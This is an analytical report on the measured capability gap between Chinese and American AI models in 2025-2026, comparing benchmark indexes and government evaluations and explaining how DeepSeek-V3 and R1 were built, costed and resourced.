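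Both answers are valid. Matching dates gives the age of the leader's equivalent model, while dividing the gap by the pace of progress gives the time the leader would normally need to cover it. The answers differ because progress comes in jumps, and the frontier had just had several large ones. It gained 11 points between October 2025 and April 2026, a rate of about 21 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes less than five months. That choice of dates makes the pace look high, since it was about 15 points a year between August 2025 and June 2026.

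### Epoch AI's two series

The longest series compares countries. According to Epoch AI, whose data for this comparison end in December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Epoch matches dates day by day and counts models as equal if they are within one point of each other. The lag has ranged from four months to 14, and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025, and no Chinese model passed it until Kimi K2.5 did in January 2026, nine months later.

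A second series compares open-weight models with closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, and the four-month figure for early 2026 is the updated estimate. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet China is seven months behind and open models only three. This is partly because the open-weight group also includes American models, such as Meta's Llama family, which were ahead of the Chinese ones for much of 2023 and 2024. The rest of the difference is probably due to the lenient rule. Subtracting one series from the other would be a mistake.

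The table below uses scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. It includes only models that were the best Chinese model on the day they came out. The last two columns compare each model with the American frontier on that day.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Points behind | Months since a better American model appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
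| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

Measured in months, Chinese developers lost ground during 2025 and have been four to six months behind at each new release since. The gap in points roughly tripled between July 2025 and May 2026, then fell by a third with Kimi K3. The two measures differ because scores now rise faster, so the same lag in months is a larger gap in points. At the old pace of 6 points a year, a seven-month lag was 3.5 points, and at 14 points a year it is about 8.

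DeepSeek-R1's five-week gap depends partly on when OpenAI happened to release its models. R1 scored between OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, which scored 142.7, and OpenAI's previous best, from September, which scored 136.6. The gap is 1.1 months measured from o1 and 4.3 months measured from the September model. With so few American releases to compare R1 with, the true figure could be anywhere in between.

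A lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was about seven months behind. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the next day, and the lag fell to 4.4 months, although only the models on sale had changed. People tend to write about the gap just after a big launch, when it looks smallest.

Even on launch day, Kimi K3's lag is less certain than most headlines suggest. The 90 per cent interval for its score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put it seven months behind at the low end and less than three months behind at the high end.

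### Tests that developers could not practise on

In April 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. CAISI uses a simpler version of the ECI's statistics, in which the difference between a model's capability and a task's difficulty determines the odds of success. Each additional 400 points of capability multiplies those odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving it.

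DeepSeek's own results had suggested a much smaller gap. They put V4 level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old, whereas CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two sets of results diverge most on tests whose contents are not public. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's competition-mathematics tests, by one to five percentage points. But it scored 44 per cent to Opus's 60 on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, and 46 to 63 on abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

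One explanation is that DeepSeek trained its model with the public tests in mind. Epoch AI considers this plausible for open-weight developers generally, whose models seem to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do. But every leading model also scores above 90 per cent on the mathematics tests, so those tests couldn't have shown a large gap even if there was one. Comparing PortBench with SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, is fairer because both involve programming and neither is close to its ceiling. DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus by only five points on SWE-Bench Verified. PortBench is harder, though, and nobody can say how much of the extra 11 points in its gap comes from that.

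CAISI belongs to one side of this competition, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro agrees with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI gives V4 Pro 149.2 points on the ECI, just under GPT-5, which puts it eight and a half months behind by strict matching. CAISI used V4 as the best Chinese model it had tested. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores nearly two points higher on the ECI and is only five months behind. Such a small difference in score shortens the gap by more than three months because the American frontier hardly moved between August and November 2025. Some of the apparent disagreement between eight months and four therefore comes from the choice of Chinese model.

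CAISI next found a shorter gap. It judged GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) again found weak performance on PortBench, where the model scored 42 per cent, no better than DeepSeek V4. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between two newer versions of Claude Opus, the better of which, Opus 4.8, scored 61 per cent on the same test.

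In computer security, the lag seems to have narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It later found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in this area, level with Opus 4.6. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to give a gap of four to eight months, which had narrowed over two years.

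### Gaps expressed as percentages

The smallest published gaps are usually given without a figure in months. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 said the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", and put it at 2.7 per cent in March. The figure uses ratings from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, ahead of ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

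A percentage of such a rating has no useful meaning, because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model, users would make the same choices as before but the gap would shrink from 2.7 per cent to 1.6. The difference in points is more informative. A lead of 40 points means that users should prefer the leader's answer

*1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) = 56 per cent*

of the time, counting ties as half. This is a small advantage, though many of the requests people type into a chatbot are too easy to reveal a large one. The AI Index's own figures also suggest that the gap had widened. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was only 0.4 per cent behind o1, which corresponds to a preference of about 51 per cent.

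The gap narrows much faster in a series from Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reports in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* that the series put the Chinese shortfall at an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the year to mid-2026, then at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. Bloomberg's analysts attributed much of the narrowing to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. They added that American laboratories use a large amount of computing to raise performance, while Chinese ones give up some performance for efficiency.

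On any test with a maximum score, the follower's percentage shortfall can shrink even when the follower is not catching up. If the leader scores 80 and the follower 72, the shortfall is 10 per cent. If they score 95 and 92 a year later, it is 3 per cent. But the leader's odds of solving a typical task have risen from 1.56 to 1.65 times the follower's, so on that measure the follower has fallen slightly further behind. The decline reported by Bloomberg Intelligence is steep enough that this effect may not explain all of it, but a falling percentage on its own is poor evidence that the lag is shrinking.

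### Half the time in each era

The best-known argument that followers catch up quickly comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark is tied to the period that produced it, so one continuous trend is misleading. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each, most of which they ran themselves. In each era, they set the best model's score to 100 and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model.

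The first era began with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 75.7 on a mixture of school mathematics, short programs and general knowledge. Llama 2 scored 39.9 in July 2023. Open models closed the gap a year later, when Meta released the largest Llama 3.1, about 17 months after OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 came within 12.1 points of it in January 2025, and an updated R1 closed the gap that May, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

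The third era is about agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer. Cloutier and colleagues start it with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. GPT-5.2, released a little after Opus 4.5, scored higher on their tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

The sequence of 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months depends on the starting model chosen for each era. Starting the third era with GPT-5.2 would change 4.8 months to six. The choice of tests matters even more. On the ECI, the original DeepSeek-R1 had already beaten o1-preview in January 2025, which shortens the second era from 8.5 months to 4.3. Kimi K2.6 also beat Opus 4.5 on the ECI, so the third era still takes at most 4.8 months. The first era shortens too, because Llama 2 already matched the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo when it was released in July 2023. On these scores, the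 gap no longer halves from one era to the next, and open models have taken between four and five months to catch up each time since 2024.

The time needed to match the first model of an era also differs from the lag behind the leader, because leaders keep releasing new models while followers catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the third era, compared with 120 days between frontier releases in the second and 213 in the first. By the time Kimi K2.6 had passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.5 twice. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead with a new kind of model, others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump. Their figures support this cycle better than they support the halving.

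### Kimi K3

In July 2026, nearly every method of measuring the gap was applied to one model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. It launched on 16 July, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat both in Arena's test of front-end coding (building web pages) and finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in general text at a 40 per cent lower cost. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". In 2022, some experts had put it at three years or more.

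Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable on 12. scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent. The list had no tests of computer security, biology or long documents, and hardly any serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

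The general indexes disagree as well. Using the same method for both, scaling01 calculates that Kimi K3 is 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The results differ mainly because of what goes into each index. People chose the Artificial Analysis weights by hand, and agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the score. The ECI instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results. Scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a guide to everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better measure of general ability. That distinction is sensible, although a customer who wants a coding agent may care only about the Artificial Analysis score.

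The followers did worst on security tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models try to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The leading American models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code they chose on the victim's machine, on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Only a handful of models had ever completed the whole attack, but Kimi K3 did so once in ten tries.

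Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own composite index, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They explained that Anthropic has built better software around its model, and that a developer can raise its score on a public benchmark by building practice tasks that closely resemble it. Their preference is only one office's opinion, but it casts particular doubt on their index because they had chosen the tests with real work in mind.

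The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reached a similar view. In *On Kimi K3*, he estimated that the model was at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. He wrote that the gap was fewer months than before, but that "the months are denser now". He thought the model was closer in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent, and further behind in the main training that comes first. He also noted that Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with far more text per answer than in comparable tests of Fable or Sol.

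### Models that stay inside the company

All these lags start from release dates, and a developer has a model before it sells it. If the leader waits *d_L* between finishing a model and releasing it, and the follower waits *d_F*, then

*real lag = lag between releases + d_L − d_F*

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 218 days after it finished training the model. Adding those seven months to the 14 months a Chinese developer took to pass GPT-4 gives a real lag of 21 months, minus however long the Chinese developer waited to release its own model. This correction can be as large as the lag people usually quote.

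The delay between finishing a model and releasing it might also have changed over time, which could create a false trend. Cloutier and colleagues considered whether longer safety testing at OpenAI and Anthropic had made open models appear to catch up faster, and thought it had not. They compared GPT-4, which OpenAI released 218 days after training it, with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from general sale in April 2026. Assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, it released the related Fable 5 114 days later, in June. If leaders' delays really have fallen that much, the real lag has shrunk by more than the release dates show. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, especially when one of the dates is a guess. Followers' delays are mostly unknown, though scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing at American laboratories may add about a month to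 the gap.

Mythos allows a rough estimate of how withholding a model affects the publicly measured gap. Anthropic announced a preview version on 7 April and gave it only to selected organizations, but its own staff had been able to use a version since 24 February. Anthropic published no ordinary ECI score, so scaling01 converted the result from the company's in-house version of the index, which gave about 161, with an interval of 158 to 166. The best American model on sale on 7 April scored 158.6. GLM-5.1, the best Chinese model, came out the same day and scored 150.9.

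On those numbers, China was 7.7 points behind the models that anyone could buy and about 10 points behind Mythos. At 14 points a year, Anthropic's decision hid roughly two months of the gap, but GPT-5.5 Pro reached the same level 16 days later. Counting from February, when staff got access to Mythos, the public waited 58 days for a model at that level. The date-matched lag is the same whether or not Mythos counts as released, because the last American model that GLM-5.1 could match was from the previous autumn. A measure based on dates therefore can't show that a leader is pulling ahead in private, at least until a follower gets near the hidden model's level.

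An average over many abilities understates Mythos Preview's lead in hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold it. CAISI tested Mythos for its July report on GLM-5.2, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. Mythos scored 57 per cent of the available points in the browser-exploit test, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5, 38 for Opus 4.8 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Models on sale months after Anthropic withheld Mythos were still well behind it in this area, although GPT-5.5 beat it on a set of hacking puzzles.

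China is forecast to take longer to reach the level of Mythos than the backward-looking lag would suggest. scaling01 extended the trend of the best Chinese models and estimated that they would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with an interval of about nine to 14 months. Extending the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave late December 2026. Neither forecast accounts for changes in what followers can learn from their rivals or what chips they can buy.

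Scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back still more in July, including finished successors to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, because they were unsure what the law would let them release. If so, Kimi K3 had caught up with one generation of models while the leaders had the next one finished but unreleased.

### Steady, shrinking or growing

By the summer of 2026, there was evidence for a shrinking gap, a steady one and a growing one. Bloomberg Intelligence and SemiAnalysis reported that the gap was shrinking quickly, while the British security tests showed it shrinking more slowly. Epoch AI's scores showed a fairly steady lag in months. There was also a case that the gap was growing, since the distance in points had increased for most of a year and the trend lines that scaling01 drew through the two countries' ECI scores never met. The same method applied to the Artificial Analysis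 index projected that China would overtake the United States in late 2027.

In these results, the gap closes fastest on public tests of coding and agents. Developers know in advance what these tests cover, and customers pay for these abilities. The gap is wider on unpublished tests, hard mathematics and the more difficult kinds of hacking. Training aimed at the tests probably explains part of this difference. But Chinese developers may also have concentrated on coding because it sells, in which case they really have caught up in coding. The British and American security results are the best evidence of real narrowing, because Z.ai published no security scores for GLM-5.2 and so had less to gain from training for those tests.

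The evidence up to August 2026 favours a lag of about four to eight months in general ability, with no clear trend since early 2025, and a shorter lag in everyday coding. The finding that the lag halves every era doesn't hold on a different benchmark. The case for a growing gap depends on measuring it in points rather than months. That is reasonable for someone who cares how much more the leader's model can do, but a growing gap in points doesn't mean that followers are taking longer to reach the same level.

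The estimates diverged further in the autumn. In October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, Bloomberg Intelligence lowered its estimate of the shortfall to about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who put the lag at two to three months, or about one generation of models. It also quotes a former head of a Chinese government research academy on continuing weaknesses in difficult reasoning and tool use.

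At the end of November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. This is an upper limit on a possible future lag, so it does not contradict estimates that the present lag is two or three months, or five. A nine-month lag would also not be new, since the lag has been as long as 14 months since 2023. In April, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, and Epoch AI's scores put it eight and a half months behind.

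A lag of that size wouldn't require Chinese laboratories to slow down much. The American frontier passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March 2026. If no Chinese developer had improved on Kimi K3 by 27 November, when Ahmed's article appeared, the date-matched lag would have reached 8.8 months simply because four months had passed. DeepSeek and Z.ai released new models in the meantime, so the actual lag may well have been shorter.

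## What followers had to work with: published methods, people and chips

OpenAI stopped explaining how its best models work in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a transformer that OpenAI trained to predict text and then adjusted using human feedback, but leaves out the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Pilz and colleagues point out that in 2019 OpenAI had published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2. They thought new methods were now reaching rivals mainly through employees who changed companies, and otherwise through leaks or independent discovery.

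Chinese companies, however, kept publishing, so followers could learn from one another. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, published five papers between January 2024 and February 2025. Its papers on V3 and R1 are detailed enough for readers to work out what DeepSeek took from others, what it added and much of what it spent.

### What DeepSeek-V3 borrowed and what it added

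V3, which came out in December 2024, is a mixture of experts, a type of transformer that Google researchers had described years earlier. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts divides most of them among many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of these for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual approximation the main training run took

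*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations,*

about ten times as many as GPT-3. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times more.

DeepSeek took two other parts of the design from its own V2, which it had published that May. One was a way of dividing the model into smaller, more specialized experts. The other saves memory by compressing the numbers a model has to store about every earlier token while it writes. An ordinary transformer with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while DeepSeek's version stores 576.

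The report's main new design idea concerns the router. Routers tend to favour a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers had usually added a penalty for imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus, *b*, and had the router pick the experts with the highest values of

*s + b*

where *s* measures how well the expert suits the token. After each training step, the bonus goes down a little for overloaded experts and up for underused ones. V3 ignores the bonus when it combines the experts' outputs, so the bonus interferes less with what the model learns.

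Much of the remaining work went into using restricted chips more efficiently. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that calculates as fast but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. DeepSeek arranged the training so that chips exchanged data while they calculated and spent little time idle. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which saves memory and time. Others had tried this before, but DeepSeek said it was the first to show that it worked in a model this large.

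Little of this was a new idea about how models should learn. V3 fits Hanson's description of AI progress quite well, because it combines a published design with many details that DeepSeek got right.

### Where the $5.6 million comes from

The best-known number in the V3 report is a cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying the total hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

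| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for the main training are plausible. Spread across its 2,048 H800 chips, they come to about 54 days. Each chip would have averaged 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of the H800's peak with 16-bit numbers, which is normal for a well-run project.

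DeepSeek stated that its total for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments. The total also leaves out salaries and data. The 5,000 hours listed for post-training are too low, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early R1-series model, and those hours can't have covered training that model as well. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that American security agencies have also claimed that copying from American models let DeepSeek understate the cost.

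If DeepSeek's whole project took four times as much compute as the final run, the ratio that Cottier estimated for GPT-3, the compute would have cost about $22 million. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, cite expert estimates closer to half a billion dollars. That figure is most likely the price of the company's whole stock of chips. At around $30,000 per chip, half a billion dollars would buy almost 17,000, eight times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. A company that already had the staff, the data and a tested design could probably repeat the run for about $6 million, but getting to that point costs far more.

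V3 was also closer to the existing trend than investors seemed to think in January 2025, when their selling cut the value of American technology shares by about $1 trillion. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, six times as many as V3, but OpenAI had finished GPT-4 some 28 months earlier. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 should have fallen about 13-fold over those months, to 1.5 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek used twice that and got a somewhat better model.

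### How DeepSeek matched o1's reasoning

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Rivals could learn from the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI did not explain how it scored the model's attempts or what problems it used. It also hid the chain of thought from paying users. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI listing "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

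DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after o1-preview. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a surprisingly simple method. DeepSeek started with V3 as it was after the main training, before it had learned to behave like an assistant, and collected at least 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer could check. In training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave each answer a reward *r* of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, along with a separate reward for using the required format. Leaving format aside, each answer then got a score relative to the other 15:

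*A = (r − mean) / standard deviation*

If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to write text like the right answers and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so questions have to be hard enough that the model gets some answers wrong but easy enough that it gets some right.

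DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples to imitate at this stage. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried again. The answers of the resulting model, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this with a few thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning and about 800,000 further examples, most of them correct answers that an earlier version had written.

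All of this took 147,000 H800 hours, which cost $294,000 at the same rental price, or about 5 per cent of the cost of V3. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from China.

| Test | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (competition programming) | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 48.9 | 49.2 |
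| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but was far behind on obscure facts, which a model mostly learns during its main training. V3 had scored 24.9 on the same test of obscure facts, so the later training, which ran for less than two weeks, had added little there.

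DeepSeek was already working in this direction when o1 appeared. In February 2024 it had published the scoring method as a cheaper substitute for a 2017 OpenAI algorithm, which needs a second network about as large as the model. DeepSeek found that the older algorithm worked almost as well after careful tuning, so its own method mainly saved money. o1's launch probably helped by showing that the approach was worth a large investment, much as GPT-3 had helped DeepMind, but nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much time the launch saved.

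Hiding o1's reasoning denied rivals examples to learn from, but R1-Zero suggests that they could do without them. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models, which somewhat weakens this evidence. OpenAI does seem to have kept the method secret before the launch. Press reports of such a project date to November 2023, so OpenAI may have led in reasoning by a year or more, though for most of that time the product wasn't yet on sale.

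### Starting from someone else's base model

DeepSeek released the weights of both V3 and R1, and R1's licence lets anyone modify and sell it. A company that wanted its own reasoning model could therefore start with V3 and repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for about $294,000 in compute, instead of $5.9 million to train V3 as well. It could also copy V3's design and train new weights, which costs more but avoids months of experiments. Moonshot did this with Kimi K2, whose architecture closely follows V3's.

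AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that, according to people in the Chinese industry, DeepSeek releases a base model near the frontier and other laboratories concentrate on post-training. These laboratories also save on data. An American laboratory might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples that the vendor agrees not to resell for a month or two. Afterwards, Chinese laboratories can allegedly buy part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. On this account, they are "months behind" partly because they have to wait for the resale restriction to end and then finish a new round of post-training.

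This account is second-hand, and AI Proem treats the specific claims about Kimi and GLM as unverified. As one reader objected, the account also doesn't explain why Moonshot and Z.ai have often scored higher than DeepSeek. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier base model on another 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used for all of V3. A company just waiting for DeepSeek's next release would have had no reason to do that.

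There is better support for the weaker claim that open models let newcomers start close to the front. In November 2025 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that some Chinese companies had begun building open models only after DeepSeek's success and had needed about six months to get near the best ones (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi.

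### Researchers who changed employers

In the United States and Europe, people who left a leading AI company have built some of its strongest competitors. The GPT-3 paper and OpenAI's paper on scaling laws each had a future Anthropic founder as first author. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4, and Gul now counts it with OpenAI and Google as one of three companies competing at the frontier. One of Mistral's three founders had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind, and the other two had worked on LLaMA at Meta. They started the company in April 2023, and by September it had released a 7-billion-parameter model that it reported was better than Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

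Some senior people have moved to Chinese companies too. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead model research at ByteDance, and that December Tencent named former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist. Both moves came too late to explain V3 or R1.

DeepSeek seems to have done without such recruits. In a study published by Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 authors whose affiliations they could find, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. Hoover's June 2026 update covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of those with known affiliations, 53.5 per cent had spent their whole careers in China. Of those who had moved between countries, 70 per cent ended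 up in China.

Some of the data behind the 2025 study looks doubtful. The study lists a few DeepSeek authors as currently working at places such as Boston Children's Hospital, which suggests that the publication database mixed up people who share a name. Such errors would tend to inflate the number with American experience, so they don't undermine the main finding. A larger limitation is that a year at an American university is very different from a year inside OpenAI. The study contains little evidence that DeepSeek's researchers learned their methods at an American frontier laboratory.

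DeepSeek staff are now taking their know-how to competitors. Luo Fuli, whom the R1 paper lists as having left, went on to lead work on Xiaomi's MiMo models. According to Gul, within 12 months of their first release, those models were processing nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

### What a smaller budget buys

Followers with good methods and good people still need chips. In a model by Pilz and colleagues, the biggest spender stays ahead even as costs fall. They illustrate it with a large investor, a medium-sized one and a group with very little money.

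Suppose these three have $1 billion, $100 million and $5 million to spend on a training run, and that a new capability would cost $3.9 billion today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts yearly gains at about 3 times for algorithmic efficiency and 1.3 times for chip performance per dollar. Together, these gains divide the cost by 3.9 each year.

| Years from now | Cost of the capability | Who can afford it |
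|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.9 billion | nobody |
| 1 | $1 billion | the large investor |
| 2 | $256 million | the large investor |
| 3 | $66 million | the middling investor too |
| 4 | $17 million | the same two |
| 5 | $4.3 million | all three |

The mid-sized investor reaches the capability after about 2.7 years, 20 months behind the large one. By then the large investor can afford ten times the compute the capability requires.

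Real budgets have grown, and this makes the lag shorter than it looks here. The compute behind the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite, which is fourfold a year. With another threefold from algorithms, a leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If a follower's compute grows just as fast but is always *R* times smaller, its lag in months is

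*lag = 12 × ln R / ln 12*

A tenfold disadvantage then means the leader was at the follower's present level 11 months ago instead of 20. The lags of four to eight months that most testers found in 2026 correspond to a 2.3- to 5.2-fold disadvantage.

Osmonbekov cites a White House report that puts the American share of the world's compute at 74 per cent. That leaves 26 per cent for all other countries, so the United States would have at least 2.8 times as much as China. At that ratio, the formula gives a lag of five months. The agreement may be luck, since China has only part of the 26 per cent and national totals don't show how much compute one company can use for a single training run.

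### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold yearly gain from algorithms is the least certain number in these calculations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier one with less compute and found that the compute needed fell 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because there are so few examples. If the tenfold figure were right, effective compute would grow 40-fold a year, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be seven or eight months behind.

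*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) started from an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold in a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. The improvements it could measure directly fell short of that by a factor of at least 290. Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Switching from older networks to transformers helps little in a small model, but extrapolating the experiments to 2023 training budgets implied a 352-fold gain. Better balancing of model size against data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400-fold.

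If this is right, a follower with little compute benefits less from a published method than the leader does, and the cost of old capabilities falls more slowly for small laboratories than the usual averages suggest. The study also goes against Hanson's expectation that progress would come from many small details, since the transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Google published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published the better balance in 2022, so the leaders of the time gave away the two largest improvements. But the study covers only the main training and uses 2023 budgets, so it can't show how much efficiency leaders have gained from methods they have kept secret since.

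### Export controls and smuggled chips

The American government began restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the rules, but a year later the government restricted it too. DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally before then. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

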